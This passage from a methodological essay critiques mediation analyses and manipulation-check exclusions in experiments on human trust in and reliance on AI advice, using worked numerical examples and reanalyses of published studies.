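| 0.25 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | +0.07 | −0.37 |

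The true value of ρ in that example is 0.5, and the table shows an indirect effect of zero in that row. But a researcher who had only the data could not identify that row, because all values of ρ between −1 and 1 fit the data equally well. The choice of ρ has to come from outside the experiment.

One way to judge whether a ρ of 0.5 is plausible is to work out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce it. ρ² equals the share of the unexplained variation in trust that the confounder accounts for, multiplied by the corresponding share for reliance. To reach 0.5, the confounder could account for half of each, as disposition does in the example, or for a quarter of one and all of the other. Zhang and Ding (2022), in *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, express the same idea as a single "robustness value", the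 smallest share that could overturn the result if the confounder accounted for no more than that share of any of the variables. In the 83% example it is about 43%, which is lower than half because they measure the share for reliance after holding trust constant.

The hidden confounder can be a combination of many things, which together could account for half of the variation. Here both answers come from the same person, a few minutes apart. If both are questionnaire scores, that person's liking for technology, mood, habit of ticking high numbers and wish to seem consistent all push the two scores in the same direction, so a ρ of 0.5 is easy to believe. It is less plausible when the researchers measure reliance by counting decisions.

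The comparison with counted decisions is less reassuring than it looks, because the indirect effect always vanishes when ρ equals r. "The result holds unless ρ exceeds 0.5" therefore just means that trust and reliance correlate at 0.5 within each condition. If the correlation of 0.25 in the student-records experiment holds within each condition, a ρ of only 0.25 would remove any indirect effect there. In each study, readers have to judge whether influences other than trust could explain all of the observed correlation.

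A robustness value means little unless it can be compared with the strength of a measured confounder. Suppose the researchers asked about disposition beforehand, and it accounts for 10% of the variation in trust and 10% of the remaining variation in reliance among people with equal trust. Hidden influences would have to be about four times as strong as disposition to reach a robustness value of 43%. That would be modest support for mediation, provided that the disposition questionnaire was accurate and nobody had overlooked a more important confounder.

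Imai and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective threshold for ρ and suggest comparing similar studies. In the immigration experiment, the estimated indirect effect was zero when ρ was 0.43, and its confidence interval included zero once ρ exceeded 0.34. A comparison can show that one result is more fragile than another, but both may still be wrong. The method also doesn't cover confounders that the treatment changes, so it can't account for people checking the advice because of the warning.

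Researchers can test the assumptions to some extent if they make the stronger claim that the warning affects reliance only through trust. If that is true and nothing confounds trust and reliance, warned and unwarned people with equal trust should rely on the AI equally. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) uses this to test both conditions at once. A difference between the groups means that at least one condition is false. No difference is weaker evidence, because a direct effect and confounding can cancel out. They cancel exactly in the version of the 83% example where trust falls by 0.6 instead of 0.5.

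### Showing only that the warning changed trust

Many researchers who distrust these assumptions show only that the warning lowered trust, an effect that random assignment does identify, and present this as a sign that trust is part of the mechanism. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, call this an intermediate outcome test. They surveyed 487 empirical papers from three leading political science journals in 2022 and 2023, of which 161 had at least one quantitative test of a mechanism. Only 16 of those 161 used formal mediation analysis, while about 40% used intermediate outcome tests.

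When the warning changes trust in these tests, some researchers take that as evidence that trust is the mechanism. Others claim only that trust cannot be the mechanism if the warning has no effect on it. Both inferences can be wrong, because the average effect on trust does not show whose trust changed. The table shows how two invented populations of 100 people respond to wrong advice when the warning is on the screen.

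| Population | People | Warning's effect on trust | When they accept wrong advice | Change that comes through trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | High to low | Only if trust is high | 20 fewer accept |
| A | 20 | Low to high | Never | None |
| A | 60 | None | Only if trust is high | None |
| B | 30 | High to low | Never | None |
| B | 70 | None | Only if trust is high | None |

In population A, the warning lowers trust in 20 people and raises it in 20 others, perhaps because they take it as a sign of honesty. The average effect on trust is zero, so the test would rule out trust as a mediator, even though lower trust reduces acceptance by 20 percentage points. In population B, the warning lowers trust in 30 people and raises it in nobody, and trust decides whether 70 people accept the advice. The indirect effect is zero because none of those 30 people are among the 70.

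Even when both average effects are known, the indirect effect inferred from them can have the wrong sign. In a population constructed by Imai and colleagues, the treatment raises the mediator by 0.2 on average and the mediator raises the outcome by 0.2 on average. The indirect effect is nevertheless −0.2, because the treatment raises the mediator only in people for whom a higher mediator lowers the outcome.

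Blackwell and colleagues examined these possibilities for a treatment, mediator and outcome that each have two values. They used bounds on the indirect effect that include every value consistent with the data and random assignment. These bounds always contain positive values, negative values and zero, even in an unlimited sample. Without further assumptions, an intermediate outcome test therefore cannot establish a mechanism or rule one out.

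The test becomes more useful if we assume monotonicity, meaning that the treatment never moves anyone's mediator in the opposite direction. The warning then raises nobody's trust, which excludes population A, and the indirect effect can't be larger than the effect on trust. If the warning moves 5% of people from high to low trust, it can change acceptance through trust by at most 5 percentage points. A similar assumption underlies the argument that the small fall in trust after the warning about sycophantic chatbots could have had only a small influence on people's judgements. But monotonicity does not exclude population B, so a large effect on trust still would not establish the mechanism.

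In one experiment that Blackwell and colleagues reanalysed, reading and summarising a story about a transgender person or an undocumented immigrant reduced prejudice by 3 percentage points and raised concern about the group's suffering by 4. With random assignment alone, the indirect effect through concern could lie between −39 and +50 points. Also assuming monotonicity narrowed the range to between −5 and +4, which still allows concern to explain all of the reduction in prejudice or none of it.

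Monotonicity is also hard to verify, since it has to hold for every individual. *Nonparametric Bounds in Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) calls assumptions of this kind strong and untestable, though sometimes reasonable. Researchers can at least look for groups in which the average effect is opposite to the assumed direction. Blackwell and colleagues found such groups for every mediator they examined in the prejudice experiment, although a few estimates will fall below zero by chance. Finding none would not establish monotonicity, because people in the same group can respond in opposite directions.

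They recommend looking for predictions that differ between the rival explanations. If a warning only lowers trust, people should follow less advice, both right and wrong. If it makes them check the advice, they should reject more wrong advice but need not reject more right advice. In the law-test study, people who saw the disclaimer followed wrong advice less often than the control group, but there was no sign that they followed right advice less often. This result supports checking slightly more than lower trust, and it does not require regressing reliance on trust.

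## Mediation claims in published human-AI experiments

To explain how an interface feature affects people's reliance on AI, researchers often randomise the feature and then fit a path model, a set of regressions joined into one causal diagram. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) randomised explanations to test whether they help people follow right advice and resist wrong advice, and whether they do so by changing people's trust and self-confidence. Their AI was a simple text classifier, so the experiment is poor evidence about today's systems, but they published enough numbers for readers to check the reasoning.

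### An experiment with fake hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed data from 199. Participants read 16 hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or made up. For each review they gave a first answer, saw an AI classifier's verdict, and then gave a final answer, rating their confidence both times. A random half also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the verdict. The classifier was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on eight and wrong on the other eight. Participants received feedback on two practice reviews and none after that.

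Like Bo and colleagues in the law-test study, the researchers counted only cases where the first answer differed from the advice. They defined two ratios:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice after a wrong first answer ÷ all cases of right advice after a wrong first answer

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases of wrong advice after a right first answer

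A perfect user would score 1 on both. Over-reliance, on this measure, is 1 minus the second ratio.

| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% | p = .05 |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% | p = .54 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% | not significant |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% | not significant |
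| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 | not significant |

Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, because that would also have significantly reduced self-reliance. But self-reliance fell slightly, and the published t-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 5. That range includes a fall of 9 points, which would match the rise in AI reliance. To show that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, the researchers would have to test whether the two effects differ.

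*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) includes such a test. Explanations significantly increased how often people followed right advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The effect of explanations on following advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = .40), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

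The hotel-review paper also reports that explanations improved performance. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points after advice with explanations and fell by 1.6 points after advice without them, a significant difference. But about 40% of the difference comes from the explanation group's less accurate first answers, which left that group more room to improve.

### What the path model adds

The path model has two outcomes, AI reliance (how often people switch to correct advice) and self-reliance (how often they keep their own correct answers). Explanations can affect both directly, through trust, or through the change in a person's confidence after seeing the advice. Explanations had no detectable effect on trust. One extra point of trust went with about 6 percentage points more AI reliance and 5 points less self-reliance, and both associations were clearly significant.

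Schemmer and colleagues describe these associations as effects of trust, but they did not randomise trust, and participants rated it only after all 16 reviews. Participants who had repeatedly accepted the AI's verdicts, without learning that half of its verdicts were wrong, might well have rated it as trustworthy as a result. A favourable disposition towards technology could also raise both trust and acceptance of the AI's verdicts.

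The randomised comparison is better evidence on whether explanations worked through trust. The confidence interval for the effect of explanations on trust runs from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.3. Even if each point of trust caused 6 points more AI reliance in everyone, a rise of 0.3 would account for only about 2 of the 9 points that explanations added to reliance. Trust is therefore unlikely to explain much of the result, unless explanations raised trust in some people and lowered it in others, and trust affects reliance differently in the two groups.

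Schemmer and colleagues conclude from three results that confidence partially mediates the effect of explanations on AI reliance. Explanations predicted a larger rise in confidence (z = 2.30), and a larger rise in confidence predicted more AI reliance (z = 1.84). Adding confidence to the model also weakened the direct path from explanations to AI reliance.

The second path is not significant at the usual 5% level, and the evidence for the two together is weaker still. A common approximation for the product of two paths multiplies the z-values and divides by the square root of the sum of their squares:

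z = (2.30 × 1.84) / √(2.30² + 1.84²) ≈ 1.4

This corresponds to a p-value of about .15. The estimated indirect effect is also small. The coefficients are 0.13 for the first path and 0.11 for the second, so confidence would account for about 1.4 of the 9.3 points.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* also contradicts itself about which group's confidence rose more, in both the web version and the published PDF. According to the text, explanations increased confidence, but the results table gives an average rise of 0.19 without explanations and 0.06 with them. Judging by the other numbers, the table seems to have the groups reversed. The t-values for AI reliance and confidence have the same sign, and AI reliance was certainly higher with explanations. If both confidence paths are positive, as published, the direct effect and the two indirect effects also add up to 9.2 points, almost exactly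 the observed difference. But they would add up equally well if both paths were negative, so resolving the contradiction would require the data.

Confidence would be a doubtful mediator even with a clear sign and a larger sample. Participants rated their final confidence alongside their final answer, and switching to an answer that the AI supports may itself make a person more confident. The experiment's most defensible result is the total effect of explanations. People who saw explanations switched to right advice more often after a wrong first answer, though even this result depends on whether the two groups' ratios are comparable.

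### How the ratios can undo random assignment

A review counts towards the first ratio only if the participant's first answer was wrong. People in the explanation group had already seen explanations for two practice reviews when they started the first review, and for eleven reviews when they started the tenth. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that participants learned about the task from these explanations, and that people may learn from the AI more than they judge it. If they are right, the explanations changed participants' first answers, and the ratio is calculated from different sets of reviews in the two groups.

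In an invented example, a group without explanations at first gets 100 reviews wrong that the AI gets right. People feel unsure in 50 of these cases and switch to the AI's answer half of the time. They feel sure in the other 50 and switch 10% of the time. They switch 30 times, so relative AI reliance is 30%. If explanations teach people to answer 20 of the "sure" cases correctly by themselves and change nothing else, relative AI reliance rises to 28 out of 80, or 35%, although nobody responds differently to the advice on any remaining review. If people learn to answer 20 of the "unsure" cases instead, it falls to 20 out of 80, or 25%. Explanations then seem to make people reject correct advice, even though more of their final answers are right.

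In the real experiment, first answers were about equally accurate in both groups, so there is no sign that participants learned much. But the groups could still have made different mistakes. Each person's AI reliance score is also based on only about four reviews, so a small change in which reviews count could noticeably change the score.

Researchers can avoid the problem by collecting every first answer before the treatment begins. Jones and colleagues had participants answer 30 questions and rate their confidence in each answer before talking to an AI assistant. The researchers then chose five of those questions for discussion, so the assistant could not have influenced which questions qualified. Researchers can instead count how often people accept wrong advice across all cases where the advice is wrong. Random assignment protects that comparison, but the count includes people who would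 have made the same mistake without any advice.

### Do explanations backfire by raising trust?

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about trust, arguing that explanations can increase over-reliance because an AI that seems transparent also seems competent and responsible for the outcome. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. Of these people, 102 were randomly chosen to also see how the car's features had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers had altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time.

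After all 12 cars, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues used the competence ratings to measure trust. They also counted harmful switches, from a right answer to a wrong one, and helpful switches, from a wrong answer to a right one.

In the paper's path model, explanations raise perceived transparency, which raises trust and perceived responsibility, and both of these lead to more harmful switches. Transparency also has a direct path to fewer harmful switches, but the paths through trust and responsibility outweigh it. The paper reports a significant total effect of transparency on harmful switches.

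But this is not the total effect of the explanations. Matschak and colleagues randomised the explanations, whereas transparency is a rating that participants gave at the end. The correlation between seeing explanations and harmful switches is 0.105, below the roughly 0.14 needed for significance with 200 participants. It amounts to about 0.3 more harmful switches over 12 cars, with a confidence interval from 0.1 fewer to 0.7 more. The correlations of explanations with trust (0.097) and with perceived responsibility (0.100) are not significant either.

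The evidence for the later steps in the chain comes from comparisons between people, and random assignment contributes almost nothing to those comparisons. Readers can check this using the published table of correlations. The last column below comes from an ordinary regression that uses the six correlations among harmful switches and the three ratings, with no information about who saw explanations.

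| Predictor of harmful switches | Published path | Calculated from the correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived transparency | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Perceived responsibility of the AI | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The two sets of figures are nearly identical, so the later half of the model is a correlational study of answers and behaviour. It is subject to all the sources of bias in such studies, including a general liking for technology and a habit of ticking high numbers. The three ratings correlate with one another at 0.63 to 0.77, as we would expect if they partly share such causes.

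Perceived responsibility may also be a result of switching answers rather than a cause. One item asks whether the task outcome is "the responsibility (contribution) of the AI", and a participant who changed several answers to match the AI's could agree simply because it was true. The evidence that transparency helps is no stronger. People who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches, and the path from transparency to harmful switches turns negative only when trust and perceived responsibility are held constant.

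Matschak and colleagues compared their model with two alternatives, including one where trust and perceived responsibility influence each other. Their own model scored better by 1.3 points on BIC, a measure that rewards fit and penalises complexity, but a difference that small is usually considered negligible. Neither alternative allowed switching to influence trust.

The explanations made people feel better informed. Ratings of how much explanatory information they had received rose from 2.9 to 4.2 out of 7, and perceived transparency rose too. But the experiment did not clearly show that explanations increased over-reliance in this task, so the claim that they did so by raising trust is a hypothesis about an effect that may not exist.

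Readers can rarely make even this simple check. *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (Collins, 2025) describes reading hundreds of experimental papers and finding open data for fewer than 10% of them. Most authors did not reply to requests for data. This is one reader's experience, not a systematic count, but it suggests why so few mediation claims are reanalyzed. A short table of correlations for each condition would let readers calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result.

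Mediation software produces the same kind of output when there is no experiment. For *The Effect of Trust and its Antecedents on Robot Acceptance*, Fischer, Kim and Hong (2023) showed 239 people a picture and description of the robot Pepper and gave them all the same questionnaire. They report that perceived trustworthiness fully mediated the effect of perceived warmth on trust, with a bootstrap interval from 0.31 to 0.50. They randomised nothing, so the interval describes the precision of an association between people's answers about warmth, trustworthiness and trust.

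### A study that found no mediation

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) interpret the path model in *Personalized to Persuade* more cautiously. Their 407 participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for flood barriers in a fictional city. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants decided again. The researchers randomised whether the assistant was neutral or warm (with greetings, praise and emojis) and whether it related its explanations to the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

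Neither feature had a significant effect on trust, and the estimated indirect effects through trust were close to zero. However, people with more trust in the assistant's competence were more likely to reject the budget after talking to it. Yazan and colleagues write that this association does not establish a mechanism, because they measured trust after the decision.

The near-zero indirect effects need similar caution, because confounding can mask real mediation as well as create the appearance of it. The randomised comparisons are better evidence. Used alone, warmth and personal explanations each reduced the assistant's influence on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100, but there was little sign that either changed trust. Neither detectably changed the budget decision, so there was no clear effect on that decision for trust to explain.

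Participants who trusted the assistant's competence more lost more confidence in the experts, while those with more emotional trust in it lost less. The standardised coefficients were 0.20 and −0.20, even though the two trust scores were strongly correlated. If the researchers had averaged them into one score, they might have found no link between trust and persuasion.

### What trust questionnaires measure

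A mediation claim is about trust as a cause, but the experiment measures trust only as a score on a particular questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues asked whether the AI was reliable, trustworthy and likely to keep the participant's best interests in mind. Matschak and colleagues asked only about competence. An explanation could change one of these opinions without changing the other, so the two studies could have different findings about "trust" without contradicting each other.

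The most common questionnaire in human-AI research dates from 2000, when Jian, Bisantz and Drury developed it for automated systems. It has seven items about trust and five about distrust, which its developers treated as opposite ends of one scale. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested this assumption with 1,485 people in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2025). Each participant watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. In one video the system worked well, and in the other it failed, for example by claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Participants completed the questionnaire after each video.

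A model with a single trust factor fitted the answers poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better but still missed one of the usual standards. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below 0.06, was 0.103, compared with 0.157 for the single-factor model. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, so people who trusted a system more tended to distrust it less.

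Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting the trust and distrust scores separately. Positive emotions were related more strongly to trust than to distrust, and negative emotions more strongly to distrust, which supports their view that the two are different attitudes. But the trust items are all worded positively and the distrust items negatively, so some of the separation may come from how people respond to wording. Either possibility is a problem for a mediation analysis. If the attitudes do differ, a warning might make people more suspicious without making them think the system is less capable, and a single score would understate the change. If the difference is partly about wording, the score contains systematic error that correcting for random error would not remove.

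In the validation study, trust scores were much higher for the systems that worked than for those that failed, so the questionnaire can detect a large difference in quality. But participants only watched videos and had no advice to accept or reject, so showing that the scores predict reliance, or that trust causes it, would take separate evidence.

Some questionnaires overlap with the behaviour they are meant to explain. In the study of the robot Pepper, one trust item was "I would rely on the robot without hesitation", and the outcome was people's intention to use the robot. Answers to two such questions are almost certain to be correlated. The same problem affects the correlation of 0.425 between trust and agreement with the AI in *Show me the evidence*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation and regression coefficient,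 but interprets the questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance". On that interpretation, people who said they relied on the AI tended to do so, which is no evidence that trust caused the behaviour.

### When trust and reliance respond differently

In several experiments from 2026, a change affected trust or reliance but not both. That would be unusual if interfaces affected reliance mainly through trust. Jones and colleagues varied how often an assistant was right. Without feedback, participants' ratings of the assistant tracked its accuracy, but their reliance on it did not. They rated one assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average and still followed it in 61% of the final trials.

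In the student-records experiment, Spillner and colleagues found that the effect of explanations on trust depended on whether people had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction. When they did, those who received explanations reported slightly more trust than those who did not (3.34 against 3.20 out of 5). When people saw the prediction immediately, those who received explanations reported slightly less trust (3.09 against 3.25). There was no such pattern in how often people accepted wrong predictions. People who felt more knowledgeable about the subject also reported more trust, but their reliance on the AI was not detectably different.

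These results are a good reason not to use a questionnaire as a substitute for measuring behaviour. They do not prove that trust has no influence on reliance, because another influence could cancel out its effect, and a small effect is easy to miss.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either a generic disclaimer about AI health information or one of four more detailed sets of cards about the risks. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, more than twice as much as the banner about sycophantic chatbots did, but they did not increase people's confidence in deciding when to rely on an AI. The experiment did not measure whether people followed any advice, so it does not show whether the cards would reduce over-reliance.

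Filling the gap with the correlation between trust and agreement from another study would treat the whole correlation as causal. It also would not show whether people would reject wrong advice or right advice.

### When to ask about trust

Schemmer, Matschak, Yazan, Spillner and their colleagues all asked participants about trust after they made their decisions. This is a reasonable way to learn what people think of a system after using it, but a poor way to test whether trust caused their decisions.

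Asking about trust earlier also has disadvantages. If participants rate their trust right after a warning, before they see any advice, they have little to base the rating on, and their trust may change once they see the advice. Being asked about trust may also make participants check the advice more carefully, even if they received no warning. The experiment would then underestimate the warning's effect on people who aren't asked.

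Researchers can find out how much the order matters by randomising it, so that half of each group rates trust before the decisions and half afterwards. If people rely on the AI less when the questions come first, answering them has changed their behaviour. If trust and reliance are much more closely related when the questions come last, some of that relationship probably arises because people judge the AI by how they have just used it, or because their experience with the advice shaped both. Any relationship among those who rated trust first could still be due to confounding.

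## What happens when participants who fail a manipulation check are dropped

In an online experiment, some participants click past a warning without reading it. To find them, researchers often add a manipulation check, such as "Did the screen say that the AI can be wrong?", and drop everyone who answers incorrectly from the analysis. But the warning may have changed how people answered the check, and dropping people because of those answers can make a useless warning seem to work.

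### The case for exclusion

Participants who never read a warning dilute its measured effect. If the warning lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 10 percentage points among those who read it, and 60% of people read it, the average effect across all participants is 6 points. Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023), in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, point out that a larger sample does not solve this problem. It only gives a more precise estimate of the diluted effect. Researchers may then give up on a good idea because few people paid attention to it.

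The effect on people who read the warning can also be more useful. A hospital that trains its staff to look for the warning would learn little from an online sample in which 40% of people ignored it. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, call this the engaged average treatment effect: the effect among people who would pay attention to the treatment, or take it in, if they received it. However, comparing the people who passed a check is usually a bad way to estimate it.

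### Why the remaining groups are not comparable

Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, showed that dropping these participants can bias an estimate in either direction and by an unknown amount. The condition can affect who passes, perhaps because the question is harder in one condition or because the treatment changes how closely people read. After exclusion, the warning arm contains people who pass when they see a warning, and the control arm contains people who pass without seeing one. These groups can differ, even though random assignment made the full groups alike.

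Suppose each participant judges one piece of wrong advice. Half of each arm is careful and accepts the advice 30% of the time. The other half is careless and accepts it 60% of the time. The warning has no effect on anyone. In the control arm, everyone passes the check, because even people who read nothing will say that they saw no warning. In the warning arm, all the careful people pass, but only 40% of the careless people do. With 1,000 people in each arm, the results are:

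| | Control | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Careful people who pass | 500 | 500 |
| Careless people who pass | 500 | 200 |
| Careless people who fail | 0 | 300 |
| Acceptance among everyone | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |
| Acceptance among those who pass | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 270 of 700 (38.6%) |

After dropping participants who failed the check, the researchers would report that the warning reduced over-reliance by 6.4 points, with a p-value of about .008. That difference would come entirely from removing 300 careless people from one arm and none from the other. If the researchers kept everyone, they would correctly find no difference. Many warning experiments are probably biased in this direction, since people who overlook a warning are also likely to accept bad advice without checking it.

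### What the data show about always-passers

A fair comparison would include only always-passers, the people who would pass the check in either condition. In the example, these are the 500 careful people and 200 of the careless ones in each arm, and they accept 38.6% of the wrong advice with or without the warning. But researchers cannot identify them in the control arm, where everyone passed, without knowing how each person would have answered after seeing the warning.

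Aronow and colleagues derived bounds on the effect among always-passers, adapting earlier work by Zhang and Rubin and by Lee. With two arms, the largest share of an arm's passers who might not be always-passers is

share to remove = share failing in the other arm ÷ share passing in this arm

In the warning arm, the share of passers who would have failed in the other arm is 0 ÷ 0.7 = 0. Nobody fails in the control arm, so all 700 people who passed after seeing the warning are always-passers, and their acceptance rate is 38.6%. In the control arm, the share is 0.3 ÷ 1 = 30%, so 300 of the 1,000 people do not belong in the comparison. The researchers cannot tell from the data which 300 these are, but they can work out the two extreme cases.

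If all 300 accepted the advice, 150 of the remaining 700 (21.4%) accepted it, and the warning would have increased acceptance among always-passers by 17.1 points. If all 300 rejected the advice, 450 of the remaining 700 (64.3%) accepted it, and the warning would have reduced acceptance by 25.7 points. Without further assumptions, the experiment can only place the effect on always-passers somewhere in this range, and allowing for chance would widen the range further.

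The range shrinks quickly when fewer people fail. If everyone in the control arm passed and 5% of the warning arm failed, the range would be about 5 points wide. The one participant missing from the analysis in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment could hardly have changed the result. Adding conditions widens the range, because always-passers must pass in all of them and the failure rates of all the other arms add up. In an experiment with five arms and a 7% failure rate in each, the researchers would have to allow for removing about 30% of the passers in every arm.

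### Why equal failure rates do not make exclusion safe

Researchers sometimes defend exclusion by showing that about the same share of people failed in each condition. Different failure rates prove that the treatment affected who passed, but the treatment may also have affected who passed when the rates are equal, because different kinds of people may have failed in each condition.

Aronow and colleagues found a clear case when they repeated a survey experiment on nuclear weapons with 2,733 people. Participants read an article about a planned strike on an al-Qaeda laboratory. The article put the effectiveness of a nuclear strike at 90% and that of a conventional strike at 90%, 70% or 45%, depending on the condition. The manipulation check asked whether the article had found nuclear weapons equally, moderately more or much more effective. The failure rate was 6.4% when the conventional strike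 was described as 90% effective and 7.5% when it was described as 45% effective. But women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the 90% condition and 63.7% of those who failed in the 45% condition.

The original experiment, by Press, Sagan and Valentino, dropped everyone who failed the manipulation check and found that support for a nuclear strike rose steadily as the conventional option became less effective. In the replication, dropping those who failed gave a similar pattern. With everyone included, support was about as high when conventional weapons were 70% effective as when they were 45% effective. Some people had read the drop from 90% to 70% as large rather than moderate, so they failed the check even though they had understood the article. Dropping them weakened the original paper's main finding, that Americans have little moral objection to using nuclear weapons when they work better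 than conventional ones.

*How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (Varaine, 2022) describes an experiment in which exclusion had the opposite effect and supported a hypothesis that is probably false. Participants read a made-up news story about either economic decline or prosperity, then said which it had described. Their answers partly reflected what they already thought about the economy, so dropping those who answered wrongly tended to leave pessimists in the decline condition and optimists in the prosperity condition. This mixed the effect of their earlier beliefs with the effect of the story.

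The same could happen with a warning about AI. Suppose that, with or without the warning, the half of participants who are sceptical of AI accept 30% of wrong advice and the enthusiastic half accept 60%. A fifth of each group doesn't read the screen and answers the check from what they already believe about AI. The sceptics among them answer that the screen described the AI as fallible, and the enthusiasts answer that it didn't. As a result, 10% of participants fail in each arm, but they are all enthusiasts in the warning arm and all sceptics in the control arm. The remaining participants accept 43.3% of wrong advice with the warning and 46.7% without it, although the warning again has no effect.

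Comparing the remaining groups on age, sex or experience with AI, like comparing failure rates, can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. The groups can match on everything the researchers measured and still differ in how carefully people read. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) add in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that failing to find a significant difference is not evidence that there is none.

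Checks that participants complete before random assignment don't cause this problem, because the treatment cannot affect who passes. Dropping people who fail removes the same kinds of people from each arm, apart from chance differences. The comparison between arms is still fair, but the result applies only to people who pass.

### How common the practice is

Aronow and colleagues confirmed that 59 articles and 36 dissertations across the social sciences had dropped participants because of a manipulation check or another check after treatment. They searched for examples, so these counts show that the practice is widespread, but not what share of experiments use it. When an article was unclear, they asked its authors. All 42 sets of authors replied, and 28 confirmed that they had dropped participants.

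Montgomery and colleagues examined 75 articles with experiments from three leading political science journals, published from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them (46.7%), the researchers selected participants by a variable that the treatment might have changed, or adjusted for such a variable. In about a quarter of the 75, they dropped or selected cases in this way. In nine articles, the researchers' own analyses showed that the treatment had affected the variable they used.

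To show how badly this can distort a result, Montgomery and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,234 people about a Colorado judge. Half of them read that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee, which reduced support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But the endorsement seemed to increase support by 0.26 points among people who placed the judge's politics close to their own, and to reduce it by 0.46 points among everyone else. Both results were highly significant.

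The endorsement had made the judge look more conservative, so the people who felt close to the judge were much more conservative in the endorsement group than in the control group. Conservatives would probably view the judge more favourably even without the endorsement. Researchers could make the same mistake by testing a warning's effect separately among people who ended up with high and low trust in the AI.

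### Using the check as an instrument

Some researchers keep all participants and use the check to scale up the total effect. They treat random assignment as an instrument, meaning they assume it affects the outcome only by changing whether people notice the warning. If the warning reduces acceptance by 6 points overall and 60% of the warned group noticed it, they divide 6 by 0.6 and estimate a 10-point reduction among those who noticed. In the first example above, where the total effect was zero, this method would correctly give zero.

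The method assumes that the warning has no effect on people who fail the check, which is called an exclusion restriction. This is often hard to believe, because someone may read the warning, reject a wrong answer because of it, and forget it by the time the check appears. Suppose 90% of people read a warning that reduces acceptance among readers by 10 points, but only 70% pass the check. The average effect across all participants is 9 points, and dividing it by the 70% pass rate gives 12.9 points, more than the true effect on readers. Aronow and colleagues note that researchers cannot verify the exclusion restriction directly from the experiment's data, and that the experiment's design usually cannot guarantee it.

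Nakamura and Imai found signs of this problem in an experiment on false news. The treatment group read ten tips for spotting false stories and then answered three comprehension questions. About 82% got each question right, but only 66% got all three right, which the original researchers required to count someone as having taken in the tips. People who missed one question could still have learned something. Using a method that allows for errors in the checks, Nakamura and Imai estimated that more than 66% had taken in the tips. Their estimates of the effect on these people were larger than the total effect but smaller than the instrumental-variable estimate.

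Montgomery and colleagues recommend using instrumental variables when some people don't receive their assigned treatment. This makes more sense when researchers have a direct record of whether someone received it, such as a log showing that the page with the warning never loaded. A quiz about the warning is much less reliable evidence of whether someone received it.

### Attention and comprehension checks in AI experiments

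Experiments with AI advice commonly check whether people are paying attention and have understood the instructions. Both the reason for an exclusion and the timing of the check matter. In a later experiment on consistently wrong assistants, Jones and colleagues excluded 65 of 486 people, 31 for failing an attention check, 17 for reporting that they had consulted outside sources, and 17 for averaging less than five seconds per response.

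The exclusions for using outside sources are the most likely to depend on the treatment, because people may be more inclined to look things up when an assistant argues for a wrong answer. Dropping those people would remove some of the participants who best resisted the assistant's argument. Any bias is probably small here, because these exclusions removed only 17 people across eight groups. A larger study of a warning to verify the advice could be seriously biased, because it might exclude the people who followed the warning.

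Excluding people who answer quickly has a similar drawback. If a warning makes people slow down, the cutoff will remove more people from the control group than from the warning group. This would make the warning look less effective than it is.

Dropping participants who fail a comprehension check is risky when the instructions differ between conditions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), the AI sometimes withheld its advice from one group but always advised the other. After random assignment, participants read the instructions for their own condition and answered questions about whether the AI would always give advice. An AI that only sometimes gives advice takes more explaining, so dropping people who failed could leave that condition with participants who read more carefully, on average, than those in the other.

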